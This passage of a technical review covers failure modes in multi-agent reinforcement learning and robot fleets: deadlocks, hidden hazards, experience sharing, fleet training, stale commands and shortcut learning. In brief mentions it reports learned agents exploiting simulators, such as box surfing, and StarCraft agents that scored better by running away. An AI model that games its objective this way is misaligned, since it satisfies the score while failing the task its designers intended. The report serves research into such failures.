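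The researchers also tested planning agents, which learn nothing and compute a short route from a full map of the grid. These agents showed both the chase and the deadlock, and changing the penalty for steps in different parts of the grid fixed both failures. The comparison is useful for diagnosis because it shows that the designers' specification was enough to produce both failures without a flaw in training.

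The chase occurred in 15 of 20 random arrangements of coins, and the repairs saved at least four steps on average. However, somebody had to see each failure before designing a repair. Altmann and colleagues also caution that their worlds are simple and that real designers may not know the overall requirement exactly.

### Hazards that robots cannot observe

*Collective Conditioned Reflex* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) simulates robots that travel to a target past a hidden obstacle. The robots sense the obstacle only when they touch it and are never given its position or size.

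Robots trained with the central-critic method of Lowe and colleagues ran into the obstacle, backed away and ran into it again. They spent 41 per cent of their time in a dangerous state, and only 34 per cent got past the obstacle. State aliasing probably caused this repetitive kind of confused behaviour, because a robot that has just backed away receives nearly the same observation as one that has never touched the obstacle.

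The researchers' remedy gives each robot a simple model that predicts its next state, ŝ, from its last state and command. The robot then compares the prediction with what actually happened, s, and computes an emergency score,

E = ‖ŝ − s‖².

A collision produces a high score because the model contains no obstacle. Robots send their scores to neighbours within range. During training, a robot gains reward for moving away from a neighbour with a higher score and loses reward for approaching it. In the plotted example, only the first two robots hit the obstacle, and the others steered away without touching it. Time in danger fell to 15 per cent, and 76 per cent of the robots got past the obstacle.

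A simpler method achieved much of this. When the researchers only deducted reward for each dangerous step, 74 per cent of the robots got past, although they spent 22 per cent of their time in danger. The shared emergency score also made robots more cautious where they didn't need to be. In another test, robots could reach the target by crossing a patch of turbulence. Those with the emergency score often tried to avoid the turbulence, and their success rate fell from 97 to 84 per cent.

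### A teammate that stops working

A hardware fault can change the situation after a team has finished learning. In *Collaborative Adaptation for Recovery from Unforeseen Malfunctions in Discrete and Continuous MARL Domains*, Findik, Hasenfus and Azadeh (2024) trained four agents to collect resources on a grid. An agent gains 10 points for collecting a resource and usually loses 1 point per step for each one that remains. It can also push a stationary neighbour by one square. After 5,000 games, the researchers immobilised one agent and let the team continue learning, with extra random exploration to help it find a new routine.

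The team could still collect everything if a working agent took the last resource itself or the others pushed the immobilised agent on to one. Agents trained with value decomposition learned to push the immobilised agent towards a resource in 40 per cent of runs. In the other 60 per cent, they got stuck pushing one another or collected resources without helping it. The team's average score fell from 22.2 before the fault to −240 after it.

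The average for agents that learned separately fell only from 24 to −1. Value decomposition can prevent laziness in a healthy team, but here it left the team much less able to recover. These averages come from ten runs in one small grid, so they don't show which method would recover better elsewhere.

The immobilised agent in the experiment has a simulated hardware fault, whereas the agents that push one another have no fault and learned this behaviour. A brief incident report could easily conflate the two.

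Findik and colleagues then changed the learning program to give the immobilised agent's reward more weight. The other agents learned to push it to a resource, and the team's score rose to 37. The method requires knowing when the fault occurred and which agent has it, and the researchers assumed that a separate detector would supply this information.

Losing a teammate need not cause such trouble. Bloom, Mukherjee and Pinciroli (2022), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Aggregates of Minimalistic Robots*, simulated four or eight robots attached to one heavy cylinder. The robots sent no messages, and each sensed the others only through the movement of the load. A robot that lost power let go. Some of the policies still worked well when up to 75 per cent of the robots failed, even if no robot had failed in training. The task probably helps, because no robot has a job that only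 it can do, and a robot that lets go doesn't block the others.

The same robots sometimes stopped for a different reason. When a wall with one opening stood between them and the goal, robots with some policies followed the wall until they were level with the goal and stopped there, just short of the opening. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to a policy of simply heading for the goal. At that point the goal is directly behind the wall, so the robots push against it. A single robot with the same policy would probably stop in the same place, so the problem is probably not a failure of teamwork, though it would look like one.

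### How one agent learns from another's records

Bloom and colleagues trained a single network on the experience of all their robots and copied it to each one, much as the phone-packing fleet does. Agents can also keep separate policies and exchange only their records. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) presents a method for this that clearly shows the difficulty with off-policy data.

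Each agent has a policy and a critic, which estimates the future reward V(o) from an observation o. After an action, the agent compares the result with the critic's estimate:

A = r + γV(o′) − V(o).

Training makes an action more likely if A is positive, meaning the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if A is negative. An agent that learns alone trains only on its own records.

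With sharing, every agent sends its latest observations, actions and rewards to the others. Agent i, the learner, then adjusts its policy settings φᵢ to reduce the loss

L(φᵢ) = −log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; φᵢ) Aᵢ − λ Σ wₖ log π(aₖ | oₖ; φᵢ) Aₖ,

where the sum runs over the other agents k, the donors. The first term covers the learner's own record and the second covers the donors' records. The learner uses its own critic to compute A in both. The number λ sets how much donated experience counts overall, and the researchers used 1. The importance weight wₖ corrects for the fact that somebody else chose the action:

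wₖ = π(aₖ | oₖ; φᵢ) / π(aₖ | oₖ; φₖ).

The weight of a donor's record is the probability that the learner would have taken the action, divided by the probability that the donor would. If the donor chooses an action with probability 0.9 and the learner would choose it with probability 0.09, the weight is 0.1, so the record counts a tenth as much as one of the learner's own.

For example, suppose two robots can pass a shelf on the left or the right, and both routes are equally good. The donor goes left 90 per cent of the time and the learner 9 per cent. Out of 100 donated records, about 90 show a left turn and 10 a right turn. Each left turn gets a weight of 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, and each right turn 0.91/0.1 = 9.1. The weighted left turns then count as 9 records and the right turns as 91, which matches how often the learner itself would have made them.

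Without the weight, the learner can pick up the donor's habits even when they have no advantage. Suppose two routes are equally good and the learner's critic underestimates both by the same amount. Every record then looks better than expected, so training on it makes the recorded action more likely. In the learner's own data, these adjustments cancel out on average, because left turns are rare but each one shifts the policy more than a right turn does. In the donor's unweighted data, left turns are common and still shift the policy strongly, so the learner becomes more likely to turn left.

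Weighting can make training unstable when the two policies differ a lot, because a few records can then dominate an update. In the shelf example, ten records carry 91 per cent of the total weight. By a standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 100 donated records are equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. One collision among the ten right turns would have a large effect on the update. If the donor takes an action with probability 0.01 and the learner would take it with probability 0.9, that record has a weight of 90. The average over many such records is still correct, but individual updates can vary widely.

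In one of the simulated warehouse tasks that Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht used, most importance weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. The agents' policies stayed similar because the agents were learning from the same collective experience. Robots that specialise in different jobs might have less similar policies.

The weight also corrects only for the choice of action, not for differences in the situations the donor reached or for the donor having different partners, one of whom was the learner. The method avoids very stale records by using each batch as soon as the agents have collected it. It assumes that all agents have the same kinds of observation and action, and that what improves one agent's policy is useful to the others.

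### When sharing helps

In these experiments, sharing experience usually helped, sometimes by a large margin. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht compared their method with agents that learned alone and with a single policy trained on all the agents' data. The table gives average final scores over five runs.

| Simulated task | Learning alone | One shared policy | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
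| Catching prey together (reward) | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging on a large grid (share of food collected) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Small warehouse, four robots (deliveries) | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Larger warehouse, four robots (deliveries) | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

Sharing added less than 3 per cent to the computing time. It made no clear difference in the easiest foraging task, where agents found food readily by themselves. The largest gains came in tasks where rewards were rare and the whole group could learn from one agent's lucky success.

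The researchers suggest that sharing experience also keeps the agents improving at a similar pace. In the warehouse, a robot that learned early to deliver shelves could take all the requests, leaving the others with few rewards to learn from. This resembles the lazy agent problem, except that each robot had its own reward.

A higher score did not always mean that the agents had learned the task. In simulated StarCraft battles, where a win scored 1 and a defeat scored −1, the agents that shared experience scored better than both alternatives, but they had learned to run away instead of fighting.

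Sharing everything is less successful with Q-learning, although agents can put one another's records straight into their replay memories. The basic Q-learning update needs no importance weight, because its target uses the best next action according to the learner's own estimates, whoever chose the recorded action. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023) tested how many records agents should exchange.

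In this method, an agent shares only the records that its own estimates predicted worst. It measures the error by the size of the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, which is the difference between the old estimate and the value the record implies. A large error suggests that the record contains information new to the agent, and the method assumes that it is new to the others too.

The main test was Pursuit, a game in which several agents must surround a target from different sides. After 800,000 training steps, agents that shared selectively scored 454.5, against 181.4 for agents that shared nothing. Agents did best when they shared between 1 and 10 per cent of records. When they shared everything, they scored slightly lower than agents that shared nothing. Sharing a small random sample brought no significant gain either, so it mattered which records the agents shared as well as how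 many.

An earlier study, *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Souza, Ramos and Ralha, 2019), supports the same conclusion. It found that two agents that exchanged randomly chosen records did no better than one agent alone. With the best rule tested for choosing records, the agents needed 51 per cent fewer attempts to complete the task.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not establish why sharing everything fails in Pursuit, but one possibility is dilution. If ten agents share all their records, nine tenths of each agent's memory comes from other agents, often from policies that have since changed.

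These results seem to conflict with those in the table, where agents shared everything and did well, but the methods differ. The actor-critic agents used fresh records with importance weights, while the Q-learners stored unweighted records and reused them. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht themselves found that sharing helped less with Q-learning.

The results also depend on the task. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the actor-critic method on Pursuit. After 800,000 steps, it still performed well below the agents that shared nothing, and it needed about 8 million steps to catch up. Each group reported that its own method was stronger on tasks it had chosen, so neither set of results supports a general ranking.

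In selective sharing, the sender uses its own errors to choose which records to share. This makes sense only if the receiver is in a similar position, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't expect the rule to work between agents with very different roles.

### Sharing one network among different roles

With one shared network, agents can't choose which records to accept. An update based on one agent's experience changes the behaviour of all of them. Sharing a network can speed up learning considerably. The hide-and-seek agents shared one, and when Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own, all six strategies still appeared, but only after more games.

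A shared network has the same drawback that affects identical robots in a corridor, and how much it matters depends on the game. In Pursuit, where agents must approach from different sides, a shared network scored far below selective sharing. The two methods did about equally well in a team battle, and the shared network was clearly better in a game where a group of prey had to evade predators.

Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, also found that the benefit of sharing network parameters among all agents depends heavily on the environment, and that such sharing can harm learning. Their method automatically groups agents by their abilities and goals, so that only similar agents share parameters. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep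 one network but assign each type of agent a different part of it. This lets the types behave differently without adding parameters to train.

Poor sharing could plausibly cause a robot to act out a role meant for a teammate, which would look confused to an observer. The comparisons between sharing methods mostly report scores and include little detail about how the weaker teams moved. They show that indiscriminate sharing can reduce performance, but not how often it produces confused behaviour.

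### What might change on hardware

Simulated faults tend to be simpler than real ones. The immobilised agent on the grid stopped completely, at a known moment, whereas a real motor may weaken gradually or fail only when it is hot. The hidden-obstacle robots moved on a flat plane with simplified physics, and the researchers describe that simulator as basic. The percentages also apply only to particular simulated tasks. The 60 per cent rate of getting stuck in training runs on one grid cannot be used to estimate how many warehouse robots would get stuck after a breakdown.

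Simulation can overstate or understate how likely a failure is. The doorway deadlock depends on two agents arriving at the same step, which would happen less often with real robots because their wheels and batteries differ slightly. But robots that ignore each other could still collide in the doorway if one arrived a second after the other, and only a physical test would show how often.

An exploit may depend on something that exists only in the simulator, and box surfing almost certainly does. A wheeled robot moves by pushing against the floor. If it stands on a box and grips it, its wheels push against the box instead, the forces between the two cancel out, and the box doesn't move. Trapping opponents in a corner needs only movable opponents and a few solid boxes, so it could work with real machines if the rules of the game were the same.

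Researchers can't settle such questions by repeating the whole training process with physical robots. If each game took one minute, 380 million games would take about 720 years on one set of machines. The practical approach is to train in simulation and then move the finished policy to a robot.

An exploit learned in simulation can cause trouble on a real robot even though it no longer works. A seeker trained to surf on boxes could climb on to a real one and keep commanding a movement that has no effect. An observer who saw the stationary robot might suspect a faulty motor, but the logs would show that the motor was working and the policy was repeating an action that had succeeded only in the simulator.

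## Experiments with physical robots that pool their experience

One set of machines would need centuries to play through the hide-and-seek training, but many robots working in parallel can collect experience much faster. Google's research groups tried this with robot arms in 2016. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes three experiments.

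In one experiment, robot arms learned by trial and error to reach for targets and to open a door. A central server used their pooled records to train one shared network, which estimated the value of each possible action. Each arm added random noise to its movements so that it would try new ones. In another experiment, robot arms pushed household objects around in a bin, and researchers used the pooled recordings to train a model to predict what the camera would see after a given movement.

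In the last experiment, each arm had a different door. An instructor guided every arm by hand through the opening movement, and the arms then improved a single policy by practising with it. After a couple of hours, this policy could open a door whose handle none of the arms had seen before. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of research on connected robots, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note that a policy trained on one arm could not open an unseen door. Levine and colleagues report faster learning, but they do not report testing whether sharing could also make a robot worse.

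### What robots can share

In the door experiment, the arms sent the server only changes to the network, not their recordings. Robots can share several other things, each of which requires the robots to have something in common. The table is based on a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues.

| What the robots share | Example | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | 72 wheeled robots in different homes train one model to recognise floors | The design of the robot |
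| Human corrections | Fleet-DAgger trains one policy on corrections made to many robots | The form of observations and actions |
| Changes to a network | Four arms learn to open doors | The shared part of the network (each robot may have its own output layers) |
| Parameters of trained policies | FLEET-MERGE combines policies trained on different tasks | The structure of the network and the order of its internal units |
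| Recordings from different kinds of robot | Open X-Embodiment pools demonstrations from 22 types | A common description of gripper movements and camera views |

Raw recordings are hard to share between robots with different bodies because the same joint command affects each body differently. Turning the elbow by ten degrees moves the gripper further on a long forearm than on a short one, so a robot that copied the command could close its gripper short of the object. Open X-Embodiment avoids this by describing how the gripper moves instead of how each joint turns. One policy trained this way had an average success rate 50 per cent higher than that of methods built for individual robots.

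Averaging the parameters of two policies can fail even when the robots are identical. Suppose a small network computes two internal numbers from sensor readings x and y, then combines them into a speed. In robot A, the first number is x, the second is y, and the speed is the first minus the second. In robot B, training happened to produce them in the opposite order, and the speed is the second minus the first. Both robots therefore move at speed x − y.

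If a server averages the two networks, both internal numbers become (x + y)/2. The weights that combine them are 1 and −1 in robot A and −1 and 1 in robot B, so they average to zero. The merged policy never moves the robot, although both originals worked. FLEET-MERGE puts the internal units in matching order before averaging the networks, and in simulation performed over 50 per cent better than the alternatives.

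H-Zero trains one walking policy for humanoid robots of different builds. Nguyen and colleagues report that adding a description of each robot's body can make the policy transfer less well.

### Value estimates for mixed fleet data

Wang and colleagues trained a fleet of 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four robots restocked groceries, which covered four of the tasks. Three robots worked on each of the others: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Training began with stored data from human demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies, and sessions in which people explored how the tasks go wrong. The robots then worked for four hours and added about 60 hours of recordings. Operators stepped in when a robot needed correction.

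The average score rose from 0.76, for a policy trained only on demonstrations, to 0.95. This average combines two kinds of score, although Wang and colleagues call it a success rate of 95 per cent. Grocery attempts were scored only as successes or failures. The longer tasks have five to eight steps, and evaluators gave each step 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a flawed success or one that needed a single retry, and 0 for a failure. A robot that completed seven of eight steps cleanly but failed to serve the tea would therefore score 0.875. The final policy averaged 0.99 on the grocery tasks and 0.91 on the longer ones.

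To improve the policy, the server has to estimate how promising each situation is, which is difficult with fleet data because the pool contains very different attempts at the same task. Suppose 100 recorded attempts pass through the same moment in brewing tea. In 90 of them, the robot tilts the pot in a way that usually causes a spill, a movement with a value of 0.1. In the other ten, it uses a better movement with a value of 0.9. The average is 0.18, so the situation looks almost hopeless even though the pool contains a reliable way to succeed.

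Implicit Q-learning, an established method, still uses a single number but penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. With a nine-to-one weighting, the estimate in this example is 0.5, which is more encouraging but is not the value of either movement.

Wang and colleagues' value model outputs a probability distribution over 201 values between −0.1 and 1.1. In the example, it would put 90 per cent of the probability near 0.1 and 10 per cent near 0.9. The training program then takes a quantile, the smallest value that has at least a share τ of the probability at or below it. With τ = 0.95, the quantile is 0.9, so the better movement determines the estimate.

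The program lowers τ when the distribution is spread out, to avoid overestimating uncertain situations, and in one training run τ averaged 0.52. At that level the quantile in the example is 0.1, and the ten good attempts do not affect it. The distribution always records rare successes, but the training target uses them only when τ is high enough.

On the longer tasks, the final policy scored 0.91 with the distribution and 0.78 with a single-number estimate. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to rare successes that a single number obscures, but they did not test this explanation directly. Their other results suggest that adjusting τ also mattered a lot. Before the robots collected new data, the single-number version and the distributional version with τ fixed at 0.52 both averaged 0.84 over the eight tasks. The distributional version reached 0.88 only when τ could vary.

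For the longer tasks, the researchers first trained the value estimates by looking ten blocks of commands ahead. Looking several blocks ahead worked less well once the robots were collecting new data, so they switched to one block. They suggest this may be because a long stretch often switches from the robot's actions to an operator's, so it doesn't show what either would have achieved alone.

### How failures select what to copy

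The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study of the 96 packing robots, needs no value estimate. It copies actions only from successful attempts and uses failed attempts to decide which of those actions to copy most often.

Successful attempts go into the experience pool, which keeps only a limited window of recent attempts. From a failed attempt, the program takes a clip of up to three seconds, ending a third of a second before the attempt did. It leaves out the last frames because they may show what happened after the task had gone wrong. The clip can still miss the cause. For example, if a robot misplaces the charger early on and the operator stops the attempt when the lid won't close, the clip shows the problem with the lid but not the earlier mistake.

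The program then searches each successful attempt for the stretch that most resembles the clip. It describes every frame by its image features and joint positions, combined in a list of numbers z, and computes the average distance

c = (1/M) Σ ‖zᵢ − z′ₚ₍ᵢ₎‖,

where M is the number of frames in the clip, zᵢ describes frame i of the failure, and z′ₚ₍ᵢ₎ describes the matching frame of the success. The frames must stay in order, but the successful robot may have taken up to twice as long over the movement. The program picks the ten closest stretches, each from a different attempt, and extends them by a second at both ends.

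Every block of commands in the pool has a priority w, and training uses blocks in proportion to their priorities. After each retrieval,

w(new) = 0.88 w(old) + share of the block inside a retrieved stretch.

A new block starts with a priority of 0.5. If ten failures in a row retrieve other blocks, its priority falls to about 0.14. If all ten retrieve the whole block, its priority rises to about 6.2, and training uses it about 44 times as often as a block that none of them retrieved.

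This increase does not depend on how close the match is, so if the pool contains nothing similar to the failure, the program may raise the priority of actions that have little to do with the failure. The method also lacks the importance weights that simulated agents used to correct for actions chosen by a different policy. Instead, it limits the problem by discarding old attempts.

### Gains with large fleets and losses with small ones

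The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The table compares results from the start of this last training stage with those for the smallest and largest fleets.

| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
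| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

The gain on phone packing is far too large to be due to chance. With 120 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 71 to 85 per cent for the starting policy and 94 to 99.5 per cent for the final one. Six people operating the robots by remote control succeeded in 75 per cent of their packing trials, though one of them succeeded in only 5 out of 20.

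With the smallest fleet, performance on every task ended below that of the starting policy, though for flowers and clothes the drop was only two or three trials out of 120. The researchers point to two tasks that got worse after training on eight robots. Stool assembly fell to 75.0 per cent and phone packing to 70.8 per cent. Both of these drops are small enough that chance could explain them. The losses on packing with four robots and on charging with two are much harder to explain by chance.

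The researchers conjecture that a small fleet's successes are too uniform. This fits how retrieval works, since the program boosts the ten closest matches however poor they are. The researchers could have tested the conjecture directly by reporting how good the matches were for different fleet sizes, but they did not.

Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots had 12 times as much collection time as eight. The results therefore don't show whether the improvement came from having more robots or more data. The researchers could test this by letting eight robots work 12 times as long and comparing the policies. The study also reports only one trained policy for each fleet size, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

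The largest drops in success came in the earlier stage, when the policy learned from human corrections. For stool assembly, the policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in 76 of 120 trials, but after training on corrections from a single robot, it succeeded in only 2. For phone charging, it fell from 19 successes to 1. The researchers suggest that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Because they tested it only on other robots, the results don't show whether it still worked on the robot that had supplied the corrections.

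Corrections from a single robot helped with the two easier tasks, raising flower arranging from 35.8 to 85.8 per cent and clothes folding from 65.0 to 76.7 per cent. Adding robots did not always help. Stool assembly reached 80.0 per cent with corrections from eight robots, but only 63.3 per cent with corrections from 16. The researchers mention the human supervisors' limited attention and changes in the data as possible explanations.

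### Sensitivity to the training settings

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, using 16 robots and the phone-packing task. The starting policy had a success rate of 79.2 per cent.

| Version of the method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method, with a new policy sent out every 500 training steps | 86.7% |
| No retrieval, so training uses all successes equally | 64.2% |
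| No extra second before and after each retrieved stretch | 57.5% |
| Priorities fade faster (0.80 in place of 0.88) | 70.8% |
| Priorities fade more slowly (0.95) | 82.5% |
| New policy every 100 steps | 75.0% |
| New policy every 1,500 steps | 80.0% |

Four of the six altered versions did worse than the policy they started from. A team that built the same system with slightly different settings might have concluded that pooling experience makes robots perform worse.

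The version without retrieval simply copies the fleet's own successes. The study's mathematical analysis predicts that this will improve the policy and that retrieval will improve it further. In the experiment, retrieval did best, but plain copying lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points. One possible reason is that the analysis assumes every success in the pool came from the current policy, whereas the real pool also contained successes from earlier versions. Another, which the researchers did not test, is that the pool excluded the human demonstrations and corrections, so further training may have weakened what the policy had learned from them.

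The researchers explain the best update interval as a compromise. If the server rarely sends out new policies, the robots keep collecting data with an outdated one. If it sends them out very often, the robots may collect too little experience with each version before the next replaces it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured only success rates, not how much experience the robots collected with each version.

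### Differences between robots of one model

All the robots in this study are the same model, the AgiBot G2, but individual robots can still differ in their hardware, their calibration and how they carry out commands. The researchers therefore tested on robots that had supplied no data.

Some policies performed quite differently on the two test robots. After corrections from eight robots, the phone-charging policy succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on the first robot and 28 of 60 on the second. A policy trained by another method did better on the second robot, with 54 successes compared with 45 on the first, so neither robot was simply worse than the other. The final packing policy succeeded in 59 of 60 trials on each robot.

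The robots also differed widely during training. In the run with 96 robots, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. Some robots completed 45 attempts and others as many as 222. The researchers don't give a cause. Each robot had its own work area, so the differences may come from the setup rather than the robots themselves.

These differences affect what the fleet learns because the program copies only successful actions, so most of the examples come from robots on which the policy already works. A robot that keeps failing influences training mainly through its clips, which raise the priority of other robots' successes. If the failing robot's camera points in a slightly different direction from theirs, those successes may not show the movement it needs.

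### A command for a crashed process

The robots in a fleet also share computers and network links, and the effects of a software fault there can end up in the training data. In the packing system, each robot's control process gets its commands from servers in the cloud. If a process crashes, a command meant for it can reach the process that replaces it.

1. The control process sends an observation taken with the gripper above the charging cable, and then crashes.
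2. The cloud computes commands for that observation and holds them at the robot's reply address.
3. The system starts a new control process for the same robot, and an operator resets the table.
4. The new process sends its own observation, with the arms back at the start, and receives the old commands.

The old commands specify changes in joint position relative to where the arm is when a block begins, so the robot can execute them from almost any position without raising an error. It would then reach for a cable from the wrong place. This would fit the definition of confused behaviour, even though the policy had responded correctly to the observation it received.

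The recording would also be wrong, because it would pair the new observation with commands computed for the old one, and training would treat them as a match. In this system, the false pair would become an example to copy only if the attempt succeeded despite the wrong movement. A packing attempt contains more than 100 blocks, so a single false pair would probably have little effect. A recurring fault could do more damage, because the mistake would become part of the learned policy and remain there after the software was repaired.

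The reply stays at the address until a process collects it, so waiting does not solve the problem. The designers therefore distinguish between a station, a robot's permanent place in the fleet, and a worker, the process currently running there. Every new worker receives a unique identity. Each request includes that identity, the attempt number and the step number, and the reply repeats all three. This allows worker 2 to recognise and discard a reply addressed to worker 1.

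Identities also prevent a late report that worker 1 has failed from shutting down worker 2. A process that seems dead may only be slow, and if it recovered, two processes could send data for the same robot. The system avoids this by terminating any process that seems dead, which loses at most one unfinished attempt.

These checks identify which process requested a command, but not whether the command is good. The study describes what would happen without them, but doesn't report how many outdated commands they caught or what happened to a policy trained without them. Crashes and other faults were common enough to matter. During the 96-robot run, a new one occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, although faults took up only 1.3 per cent of the robots' working time.

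### Measured and inferred harms

Physical tests have shown that a policy can get worse after training on pooled experience. The clearest cases are the small packing and charging fleets and the version that copied successes without retrieval. Even these results do not establish that sharing caused the decline. A single robot that trained on its own successes might decline in the same way, and larger fleets improved, which suggests that some of the losses came from sharing too little. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the amount of data constant and varying only the number of robots that supplied it, but neither the 96-robot study nor Wang and colleagues report one.

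The damage from outdated commands is inferred from how the system works. Merging the robots' data might also teach them shortcuts that no single robot's data would contain, but this too is an inference, at least in these two fleet studies, which did not test for it.

Another inferred harm is that a bad update could spread through a fleet. In Wang and colleagues' published algorithm, the server sends its latest policy to every robot at fixed intervals without testing it first, so a flawed version could reach all 16 robots at once. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten knowledge-sharing systems and found that none had been examined for how unsafe updates could spread.

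## Tests of what a robot's learned representation leaves out

The two fleet studies measured how often policies succeeded, but not which parts of the observation they relied on. A policy can match its training data closely and still rely on the wrong part. To test for this, researchers change one thing, such as the camera angle or the wording of an instruction, and check whether the robot's movements change as they should.

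### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with an imagined case of two programs that learn to drive by copying a human driver. Program A receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Program B receives the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both reproduce the driver's recorded actions well, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking, not a reason to brake.

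Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, including ten stretches of braking that last 20 frames each, and the brake light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after the stretch ends, so it matches the driver on 980 frames. It would do just as well on other recordings of the same driver. But when the program drives using this rule, the light is off at the start, so the program never brakes and the light never comes on.

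The car is only an illustration. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine experimented with two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but let some of them also see the expert's previous action. In the games, that action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. When the networks had to act, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert better than the others but played worse.

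De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier study of simulated driving. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. This complicates using memory to fix state aliasing. A robot can use a record of the past to work out which of two identical junctions it has reached, but that record also contains its own recent actions, which are easy to copy.

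### Finding the cause by intervention

Recordings alone often cannot show which variables caused the expert's actions, so de Haan and colleagues let the policy act and observed the results. They first train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

Here X is the list of input variables, G is a list of ones and zeros of the same length, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so a zero hides a variable. If X lists the distance to a pedestrian, the car's speed and the brake light, G = (1, 1, 0) hides the brake light. During training, the program picks G at random each time.

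The program then runs the trained network with different masks and records the total reward for each run. In the driving example, masks that hide the light would earn more reward. With 30 variables there are about a billion masks, so the program tests a sample and uses linear regression to estimate how much each variable helps or harms. In the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of runs. In a second version, an expert says what to do in the situations where the network's actions vary most between masks. This avoids choosing masks by trial and error, but it was ineffective in the Atari games.

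The method assumes that causes and misleading cues are separate variables, which is not true of the pixels in an image. When the researchers mixed the variables of one control task, scores on that task fell. They validated the remedy only in these fairly simple simulations.

Later methods drop some of the requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with policies that copy the previous action and needs no trial runs during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state and works without querying an expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a person looked to guide the network to the relevant parts of the image.

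### How pooling creates shortcuts

A misleading cue can also come from the current scene. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and would then fail if somebody moved the bowl.

Pooling data from several sites can produce cues like this even when each site collects its data carefully. Suppose site A has a camera on the left and records only the task "put the tissue bag on the plate", while site B has a camera on the right and records only the same task with a snack bag. Both bags are always on the table.

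| | Tissue bag | Snack bag | Paper (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, left camera | 100 recordings | 0 | 100 |
| Site B, right camera | 0 | 100 recordings | 100 |

In the first two columns, the camera angle never changes within a site, so it predicts nothing there, but it predicts the task perfectly when the sites' recordings are pooled. A policy that uses the instruction and a policy that uses only the camera angle therefore fit all 200 recordings equally well. They differ only when somebody asks for the snack bag at site A.

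In the last column, where the paper task is recorded at both sites, the camera angle and the instruction no longer predict the task equally well. Going by the camera angle alone gives the right task at most half the time, while the instruction is always correct.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measure the link between a relevant factor u, such as the task, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera angle, by their normalised mutual information. This is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sites with no tasks or angles in common, it equals

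4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and angles within each site, measured in bits. One option counts as 0 bits and two equally common options as 1 bit. With one task and one angle per site, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each site had two tasks and two angles of its own, in every combination, C would be 4 and the result 0.5. Adding the shared paper task to the table brings it down to 0.4, so in this example one overlapping task does slightly more than doubling the variety at both sites.

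This measures how useful the shortcut is, but not whether a network will learn it. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn large, simple differences first. Images from two laboratories usually differ far more than two short instructions do, so a network would learn the camera angle before the words.

### Experiments on pooled robot data

Open X-Embodiment, the collection of demonstrations from 22 types of robot, has much the same structure as the first two columns of the table. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its component data sets and found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one. In a simulation, three policies trained on the collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one component data set. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task from another data set.

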